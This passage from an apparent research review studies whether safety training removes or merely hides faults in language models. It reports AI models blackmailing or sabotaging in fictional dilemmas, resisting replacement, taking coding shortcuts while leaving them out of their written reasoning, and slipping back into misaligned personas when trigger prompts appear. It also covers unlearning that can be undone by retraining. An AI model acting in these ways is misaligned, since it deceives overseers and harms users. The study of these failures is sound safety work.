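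Dilution and later SFT are both additive methods, which train the model on good answers and penalise nothing. The fault still moved into narrower situations, so penalties are not the only cause of this kind of displacement, contrary to what the slogan about subtraction suggests. A model can also fail to apply a learned alternative outside the situations its training data covered.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

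In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) kept the bad examples in the training data but added explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour to the prompts. They left these requests out when using the finished model. Suppose the training data contains programs that pass the given tests without solving the general problem. With an ordinary prompt, the model has to become more inclined to cheat to fit these examples. If the prompt asks for code that only passes the tests, an obedient model would already write something similar, so fitting the examples requires less change to its default behaviour.

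They tried this with SFT in four settings, each of which taught a useful skill together with a fault. In one, the data consisted of solutions to mathematics problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn to agree with the user as well as to do mathematics. Across the four settings, inoculation reduced the fault without much loss of the skill. It worked better than changing only the finished model's prompt, and irrelevant additions to the training prompts had a much smaller effect.

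The inoculation prompts that most strongly brought out a fault before training also tended to prevent it best. Developers can use this to choose a prompt without fine-tuning a model for every candidate, though the correlation was noisy. They also have to know in advance which fault they want to avoid. Inoculation sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and its effect sometimes weakened with longer training.

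Wichers and colleagues compare the method to preventative steering, and the earlier calculation for steering also shows its main weakness. Without the prompt, the model is left with a trait of strength t − s, where s is now what the prompt supplied during training. But when the prompt comes back, the trait returns to

(t − s) + s = t.

An experiment by Joseph Bejjani, which Dubiński and colleagues cite, fits this prediction. In a small Llama model trained on risky financial advice, the prompts that best prevented the fault also triggered it most strongly afterwards.

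Dubiński and colleagues found that other prompts could act as triggers too. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested with no system prompt, the model behaved much better than one trained without that prompt. But innocent instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

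A prompt's wording can matter more than its meaning in bringing back a suppressed behaviour. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of responses when the format appeared. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never did so when the system prompt was empty, but did so nearly every time when the training prompt was present. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona at a substantial rate, which the simple calculation above does not predict.

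These results varied a lot. One of the ten models failed to suppress the persona and was left out of the analysis. On one related prompt, some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90 per cent of the time. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back. The choice of prompt evidently matters, but two prompts are too few to show what makes a good one.

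The models in the last row of the table were trained on the same insecure code, but the user in each example gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security course. Betley's group had found no emergent misalignment in models trained this way. When Dubiński and colleagues put a similar educational request around the standard questions, 7.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, but only 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's were.

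### What reduces the remaining fault

Inoculation seems to work better when the model trains on its own responses (on-policy training). Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. With the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6 per cent of the standard questions after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's. With prompts that were similar or had the opposite meaning, the on-policy model gave no misaligned answers. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but did not help Qwen3-32B.

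Training data that includes reasoning may help too. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B, again with an inoculation prompt. When Qwen had answered without reasoning first, 18.4 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were misaligned under that prompt. The rate was 3.1 per cent when Qwen had reasoned first and the data included its reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning supplies an innocent explanation, for instance that the user wants a wrong answer. But when they deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it, the rate was still only 6.3 per cent, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the format or differences in the answers.

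Both findings may help explain why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own responses and reason before answering. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment there by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. But the tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they could not show how the models would behave with it. Cheating on a coding task is also less closely associated with malice than impersonating Hitler, which may make it easier to excuse.

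A newer method, recontextualisation, reverses the arrangement. Developers collect the model's responses to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train it on those responses paired with prompts that permit misbehaviour. This trains the model to behave well even when misbehaviour is permitted, which should make permission less likely to trigger it.

Dubiński and colleagues still think the three remedies can be worth using, because they often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and tend to lower it on prompts with a cue. The gain can be large. If u is the rate of misaligned answers without the cue, c the rate with it and f the share of prompts that contain it, the overall rate is

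f × c + (1 − f) × u.

If one prompt in a hundred resembles the coding prompt, GPT-4o trained on data containing 20 per cent insecure code gives misaligned answers at most about 0.6 per cent of the time overall, compared with 20 per cent or more for Betley's model trained only on insecure code. But the problem is still serious for people whose prompts happen to contain the cue, and an attacker who learned the cue could use it every time. The Hitler experiment is an exception to the general improvement, because inoculated models adopted the persona more often with the training prompt than uninoculated models did without it.

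### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

A fault can also become hidden while the situation stays the same. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for shortcuts such as passing a program's tests without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the training signal acted directly on this written reasoning.

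During the run, terms related to such cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, which suggested a large drop in openly discussed shortcuts. But features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

The reasoning had become more misleading, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, as the features associated with them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there would be 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80. Most of the 61 per cent drop would therefore reflect the model writing less about its shortcuts, or using other words for them, while the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46 and it took more shortcuts overall.

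In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop. The evidence that it also caused the extra cheating is weaker, because reinforcement learning can teach shortcuts without that pressure. The run was small and not part of any production model.

Some models may be especially prone to this kind of displacement. According to a comment in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a page on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores unusually high on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. A model that can easily leave a subject out of its reasoning when asked may also learn more easily to do so under a penalty.

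Penalising a model's reasoning targets a sign of the fault instead of the fault itself. Training on positive examples could plausibly have the same problem. If developers fine-tuned a model on reasoning that never mentions a shortcut, without checking whether the solutions took one, the model could learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

### What a test has to vary

To test whether suppression generalises, developers need prompts that differ from the suppression training in ways that might affect the fault. New questions in the same format are not enough, because the fault may depend on the format. Scenarios already used in training also show little about how the model behaves in unfamiliar ones. The most informative things to add to the prompts are features of the data that originally taught the fault, such as a coding template, and wording from any inoculation prompt, including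 in instructions with the opposite meaning. Anthropic's result also makes it important to test the model both in conversation and as an agent.

The number of answers sampled matters as much as their variety. Suppose a model misbehaves on 22.3 per cent of prompts with a cue and never without it, and the cue occurs in one ordinary prompt in a thousand. Developers would need to sample about 13,400 ordinary prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If they knew the cue and added it to every prompt, they would need 12. At the 0.41 per cent rate that remained after 10,000 good conversations, they would need about 730 even with the cue in every prompt.

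Developers may not know which data caused the fault or which of its features became cues. Dubiński and colleagues suggest making standard tests as broad as possible, or using tools that use the structure of the training data to search for unintended behaviour. They doubt that broader tests would reliably find unknown triggers. Averages can also mislead. On some of their eight questions, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, although the average kept rising.

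When researchers find a prompt that brings out bad answers, they also have to try it on models without the fault. An instruction to be politically incorrect might make an ordinary model offensive too, and only the comparison shows whether the fault is responsible. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, given how much the inoculated models differed. They need to judge a model's actions and finished work separately from its written reasoning, since training can change one without the other.

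To find out whether penalties generalise less well than positive examples, researchers would have to suppress the same fault equally well with each, using the same prompts, and then test both models with cues absent from their training. None of these experiments does that. *Sleeper Agents* comes closest because it tried both SFT and penalty-based methods on the same planted behaviour, but the behaviour persisted after all of them.

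## Training toward a replacement behaviour

Training a model not to do something in the situations developers anticipated doesn't specify what it should do in other situations. The additive proposal is to give the model a fuller picture of what to do or be, so that it can rely on more than its pretraining prior. Developers can provide this picture through example answers, documents that describe a character, or stories in which an AI behaves well. If the proposal is right, such training should improve behaviour even in situations very unlike the training data.

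Solaiman and Dennison tried an early form of this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). They set out positions on eight sensitive topics and hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions in line with those positions. Only ten of the questions covered topics the models had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. Fine-tuning on these answers made the models' output less toxic and, as judged by human raters, closer to the chosen positions. The largest model improved most. Fine-tuning on ordinary passages from books and Wikipedia reduced toxicity less.

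However, new biases replaced some of the old ones. Among the words the models used most often to describe women, "independent" replaced references to motherhood and anatomy, but so did "tomboy". For Jewish people, "intelligence", which is another stereotype, replaced derogatory words. Training on positive examples can therefore displace a fault rather than remove it, much as penalties can.

### Blackmail and the pretraining prior

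Anthropic has since developed the proposal much further. In 2025, it reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, a behaviour it called agentic misalignment. In one test, a model handling a company's email reads that it is about to be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In other tests, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

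In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour in the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's safety training might have encouraged it by accident, training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the models reverted to their pretraining prior. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, while the tests required it to act on its own. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do.

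Part of their evidence is that, in a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though it misbehaved often under its own name too. They also trained a base model, one that had only been through pretraining, on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs with good principles. After the same light chat training, this model misbehaved much less than one that had not seen the stories, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios. Reinforcement learning reduced misalignment even in a model without any special preparation, which suggests that it had not caused the problem.

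This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. The name test shows that good conduct had become partly tied to the word "Claude", much as misconduct became tied to coding prompts in the experiments on conditional misalignment, but it doesn't show where the bad conduct came from. Good stories might reduce blackmail whatever its origin. The reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it can't rule out damage from training for other abilities. Another group has run a more direct test by changing the pretraining text itself.

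### Reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios much like the tests. They collected about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude could have reached its goal unethically but did not. Then they sampled new answers with a system prompt that encouraged Claude, for example, to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed this prompt before training. Claude avoided the unethical option in both sets, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons in the second.

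In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier outage and suggests ways to speed up human decisions. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests.

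| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Test-like dilemmas, bait declined | 30 million | 15 |
| Test-like dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The first set of examples had little effect, although each one showed the desired behaviour in a situation very similar to the test. Dataset size does not explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

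The advice data matched the largest test-like dataset with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens, and did better on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios had improved the test results but had not reduced misalignment on measures further from the training data. Anthropic regards this as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

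It is less clear that reasons made the difference. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes Claude's intended character and conduct. Without this step, misalignment was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent, even though a system prompt had already encouraged answers in line with the constitution. Having the user face the dilemma was therefore not enough. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, judgement and tone together, and the researchers did not compare otherwise identical answers with and without reasons.

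Another variant trained Claude on well-behaved answers that followed a prompt telling it to "stop at nothing", which reduced misalignment further. Recontextualisation similarly trains a model to behave well under prompts that encourage bad behaviour.

### Documents and stories about a character

Example answers show what a model should do in particular conversations. To describe the character behind those answers, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents about the constitution and AIs that follow it. The documents resembled pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The researchers trained base models on them, then did a small amount of ordinary chat training.

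A large set of these documents, together with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The starting rate is higher than the one in the table, at least partly because it measures only blackmail and the model had only light chat training. Blackmail kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to about 350 million tokens.

About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", such as one that handled criticism calmly and set boundaries in difficult conversations. Many were about ordinary conversations, and none specifically targeted blackmail. Adding them reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

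Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The suggested reason is that models learn facts mainly from pretraining text, while chat data mostly teaches them how to use those facts. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, so they had not merely memorised it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this, which suggests it had not fully taken on the character.

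To see whether the gains would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them with constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions that began with better behaviour kept their advantage. This was a fairly easy test of durability, because the reinforcement learning also aimed at harmlessness. In a separate experiment, a model trained on documents about compassion for animals scored 77 per cent on a test of moral reasoning, against 40 per cent for one trained on instruction examples. That advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

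### Different lessons from the same examples

Training on documents may also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this with a toy experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*. (A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.) They trained one Llama model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both models on the same chats expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie.

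The first model then preferred affordable options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The examples were compatible with either value, and the documents determined which one each model learned.

The researchers then wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They tested its effect in scenarios where an email agent learns that it may be replaced. Training Qwen2.5-32B on documents and then on examples of good conversations cut misalignment from 68 to 5 per cent, while training on examples alone, even with written reasoning, reduced it only to 48 per cent. In Qwen3-32B, misalignment fell from 54 to 7 per cent with documents and examples, and to 14 per cent with examples alone.

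The documents mattered less when the model had enough examples. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents. Their main benefit there was that the model needed about a tenth as many examples to reach a given result.

Li and colleagues also tested whether reasons work better than rules. They expanded a five-rule spec in two ways, one adding explanations and the other adding more detailed rules. The two versions were about the same length. Both improved behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this failure fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with more detailed rules. Because the detailed rules also helped, part of the benefit credited to reasons may come from describing the desired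 conduct more fully.

The method normally trains a base model, before the model has learned that it is an AI assistant. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining* argued that this order matters, because a model that already has an identity might decide to pretend to comply for now. An author replied that the agentic tests used models that already had instruction training, to see whether the method would help finished models. So those tests don't show how well the method works when it starts from a base model.

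### Training on a reflection the model never gives

Counterfactual reflection training tries to influence behaviour without giving examples of it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers introduced it in July 2026 in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks and stopped each one partway through. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained the model only on a reflection that answered it. In one case, the model had silenced a failing test by replacing the code that saved a form with a line that only returned "False", and the reflection described this as deceptive.

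Claude had written the reflections while looking at principles from its constitution, and the researchers removed those principles before training. No test required a reflection, and the model never wrote one. On 27 tasks in which an agent had invented a software bug and then had to report its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the bug as real. On 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

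To look for a mechanism, the researchers used a tool that estimates which words a model's internal activations dispose it to say. They found that training had strengthened words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" before the model began its answer. When they deleted the directions for these words from the activations, the trained model's dishonesty score on the invented bugs rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. In the role-plays, the deletion raised the trained model's score to 0.23 and the original model's to 0.48, so most of the difference between the two remained.

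For invented bugs, training added something like a wrapper that kept the model honest, and the old behaviour returned when the researchers removed it. The method was purely additive, so teaching a replacement does not guarantee that the old behaviour is removed.

The method can also overcorrect. In a small independent test, a Qwen model had learned to agree with users about arithmetic. Reflection training cut its agreement with wrong answers from 52 to 2 per cent, but the model then disputed 54 per cent of correct answers, compared with 13 per cent before any of this training. The test used one model and one training run, but it is a clear case of displacement.

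### Adding good text or removing bad text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared adding good pretraining data with removing bad data, a comparison missing from the experiments above. They wanted to know whether stories and articles about misbehaving AIs make models misbehave, and whether developers would do better to remove such text or to add text about well-behaved AIs.

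The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For the filtered model, they excluded documents that mentioned AI companies, technical terms or famous fictional machines, or that combined words like "robot" with words like "kills". This removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. They trained other models on the original text plus additional documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly.

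Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered the AI one aligned and one misaligned action. The added documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of them, with thousands of documents per question. The other questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Its last column gives the result on the questions with matching documents after further training with SFT and DPO.

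| Pretraining text | Matched questions (%) | Unmatched questions (%) | Matched, after SFT and DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| AI text removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| AI text removed, well-behaved AIs added | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 |

Adding good text worked much better than removing text about AI. The benefit carried over to the unmatched questions and partly persisted through later training. Also removing the text about AI helped a little at first, but had no consistent benefit after SFT and DPO. The effect of the good text also persisted through another 730 million tokens of training on quizzes and programming, without the reversion expected from Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity.

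The results also support Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail, since they show that pretraining text can affect how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. But the evidence is mixed. Models trained on documents about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining behaved better after SFT and DPO than models trained on unchanged text. When the researchers added such documents only at the end of pretraining, misalignment after SFT and DPO was 45.7 per cent, higher than with unchanged text.

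The experiment's design favours addition over subtraction in several ways. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI along with the bad examples, so the filtered model knew less about how an AI might act at all. The added documents directly covered the kinds of choices in the test. Each question had only two options, so guessing would give 50 per cent, and the baseline of 44.7 per cent may partly reflect confusion. The good documents also explained why the AI had rejected the bad action, so they taught what not to do as well.

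Tice and colleagues also tried adding hundreds of millions of tokens of fiction, including classic novels rewritten to feature a loyal AI companion, but this worked far less well than adding documents about high-stakes choices. They suggest that too much of the fiction was plot and scenery, or that their small models could not generalise from everyday kindness to dangerous decisions. Even the documents about high-stakes choices did not protect models from emergent misalignment. They pretrained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

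Filtering also does not penalise something the model already does, so even this experiment does not show whether examples correct an existing fault better than penalties do.

### How far the effect reaches

Results have been less encouraging with larger models and more realistic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment that used Tice and colleagues' documents to train a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

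On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences. On most tests in ordinary chat, the two versions trained on extra documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the version without them. When the models acted as agents, all three had similar average scores. The version trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did best on one benchmark of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to a model, helping it learn good behaviour from later training. If so, the subject of the documents mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well.

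A small share of conflicting examples can also override a midtrained character. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either to follow a charter of fair rules or to make the most money. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter lowered the rate to 13 per cent.

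The small number makes more sense given that the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so all the fine-tuning evidence about which one to follow came from those 164. The documents seem to have worked as a tiebreaker, as they did in the cheese experiment. It is more worrying that the two models discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, because a developer who only talked to them would not have noticed the difference.

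Another of their experiments tested whether documents describing a character affect behaviour that the fine-tuning examples never show. The charter had seven rules, and the examples demonstrated five of them. Fine-tuning taught those five fully, with or without the documents. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller Gemma model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of these two rules with more general descriptions.

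The documents also had less influence when reinforcement learning replaced SFT. In a version of Gemma 4 that did not reason before answering, the documents increased charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. When the model did reason, its reasoning often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but it still chose profit. The gains that lasted at Anthropic may therefore have depended on reinforcement learning that rewarded the values promoted in the documents.

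### Whether the sign of the signal matters

The Anthropic results do little to show that additive training works better than subtractive training, because nearly all the comparisons are between kinds of positive data. The plain examples of declining the bait were as additive as the advice to users, yet they cut misalignment only from 22 to 15 per cent. A positive signal is therefore not enough, and the successes may owe more to breadth and reasoning.

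Google DeepMind came closer to directly testing whether it matters if training uses positive or negative examples. Its interpretability team wrote a list of good traits for Gemini 3 Flash and taught them with example conversations. This helped on all four of the team's safety tests, which included blackmail-like dilemmas and long conversations with a deluded user. Midtraining on documents helped on most of them. The team then tried a variant of DPO, which added a rejected response to each example. The results were sometimes slightly better than with positive examples alone, but the training was harder to keep stable, and the team concluded that the rejected responses were not worth adding.

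That is evidence against adding penalties to good examples, at least with this method. It doesn't show what penalties could do alone, and they have worked well that way in mathematics. Positive examples also caused problems. When the team trained Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, each example was sensible, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?".

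Other results from Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that whether training is additive or subtractive matters less than its content. They report similar effects from using the same dilemmas in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. In another experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning tasks built around harmful requests. Scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster, even though the requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them. More varied situations therefore helped even when the training signal was partly subtractive.

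In a fairer comparison, researchers would train on the same dilemmas with either examples or penalties, and in each case judge either the action alone or the reasoning as well. If judging the reasoning helped equally with examples and penalties, the advantage would come from the content. Penalties might still do worse, because Claude wrote its best-reasoned answers with extra instructions and a round of rewriting, and its ordinary answers may have included few of that quality for training to favour.

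## Removing knowledge for good: unlearning, filtering and isolation

The experiments with good examples and character documents measured how often a model misbehaved, not whether the old behaviour was still in its weights. Checking the weights would require a comparable model that never had the behaviour. No such model exists for a tendency such as flattery, because every model pretrained on human text picks up some of it. Knowledge is easier to study because researchers can train a second model on the same data without the texts about some subject. They use this model, often called the oracle, as the standard for removal. The goal of unlearning is to bring a finished model to the same state without training it again from scratch.

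### Two recovery curves

Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of four-option questions about a subject correctly, and unlearning lowers its score to 25 per cent, the same as guessing. The oracle also scores 25 per cent. Researchers then retrain both models on material about the subject and test them during the retraining. These invented figures show what would happen if unlearning had only hidden the knowledge.

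| Retraining steps | Unlearned model (% correct) | Oracle (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 62 | 29 |
| 200 | 69 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 66 |

Before retraining, the two models look the same. The difference appears in the early rows, because 50 steps are enough to bring back old knowledge but not to teach the subject. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the two columns would match. The last row is less informative, because by then the oracle has had enough material to learn the subject too.

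Often there is no oracle. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test unlearning without one. They retrain the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and test it on others that can't be worked out from them. The year of one event, for example, doesn't reveal the year of another. If accuracy recovers on the facts left out of the retraining, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

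They also give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had reflected that, the weights of a model that had truly forgotten the year would not be predictably different.

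A failed attempt at recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. Some unlearning methods are designed to make later fine-tuning difficult, so an attempt may fail only because the attacker chose the wrong settings. Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates against one such method and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

The best-known early attempt at unlearning is *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), a Microsoft experiment. The researchers estimated what their model would have written if it had never seen the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on those estimates. Afterwards the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and gave his two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon".

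Within months, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) reported that the removal was harder than the original paper had suggested. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that the model, when asked the questions in Russian, correctly explained that Harry Potter was a character in J.K. Rowling's novels. A short string of odd tokens also made the model produce a quotation from Dumbledore.

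A model that can give facts about Harry Potter in Russian still has them. But a model could know some of these facts even if developers removed the books perfectly, since it could learn who Harry Potter is from newspapers. Success depends on whether developers want to remove particular texts or all knowledge of their subject.

Deeb and Roger measured the problem in Llama 3 8B, using facts it had learned in pretraining, such as the dates of historical events. They tested three unlearning methods. The first combined gradient ascent on the facts with ordinary training on other text. The second, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes text about the unwanted subject. The third trained the model on wrong answers. For each method, they chose a strength that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. They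 then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others.

The paper's headline result is that this recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. It would be easy to read that as the share of forgotten facts that came back, but the figure is a ratio of two test scores:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

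If the original model scored 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 62. Guessing alone would score 25, so the unlearned model would have regained about 37 of the 45 points above chance, or 81 per cent. That is still most of the lost knowledge, and the retraining could not have taught the model the answers.

Training on wrong answers is additive, and it failed too. It initially lowered accuracy less than the other methods did, and retraining brought the right answers back. Eldan and Russinovich's method was also additive, so penalties can't be the only reason unlearning fails.

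One of Deeb and Roger's tests gave the opposite result. They fine-tuned the model on the birthdays of invented people, then made it unlearn them. For gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, so accuracy was too. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached as much as 31 per cent after the same retraining, so those two methods may have come close to real removal, though RMU did not. Knowledge recently learned in fine-tuning is apparently easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. This is only one dataset, but it is another reason to doubt that success with planted faults will carry over to natural ones.

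### Unlearning in 2026

Most unlearning methods still fail when researchers retrain the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, describes a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. Those examples can't have taught the model anything about the subject. The researchers concluded that unlearning and ordinary safety training were similarly fragile because both mainly obscure knowledge.

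The survey also suggests why negative preference optimisation (NPO) is fragile. NPO, a common method that resembles DPO with only the rejected responses, tends to leave a model at a point where small changes to the weights undo the unlearning. Newer methods therefore simulate the most damaging small change during training and teach the model to withstand it.

Several papers from the second half of 2026 report progress, but not all of it amounts to removal. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the unlearning method NPO cut a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology to 26 per cent, about the level of guessing. Retraining on 60 examples raised it to 63 per cent. When the paper's addition to NPO was used, accuracy after the same retraining was 36 per cent. How close that is to removal depends on how much a model that had never learned the material would have gained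 from those examples.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) does make the comparison with an oracle. Its method updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every entry separately. The researchers made models forget a tenth of their dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten part. The best version, which combined the new updates with NPO, stayed close to the oracle throughout. This is the most encouraging recent result for unlearning a finished model, although an attacker might have far more material to retrain on.

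Other methods did worse. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method and its main rival were both weakened after a single pass through the forgotten material. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), one conversation that reintroduced related facts completely undid a variant of NPO. Methods that subtract from the model's logits held up better, but they do this at run time, so anyone who has the weights could switch the subtraction off.

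### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

Unlearning may fail because its targets are poor, since a penalty doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by giving a model perfect targets. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They also pretrained a second model of the same design, the oracle, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They trained a randomly initialised network to copy the oracle in the same way.

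When retrained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model quickly regained the language, while the fresh network learned it at about the same pace as the oracle. The researchers got the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

This is evidence against the idea that additive training removes what penalties only hide. The training signal gave a good target probability for every token, but the old knowledge remained.

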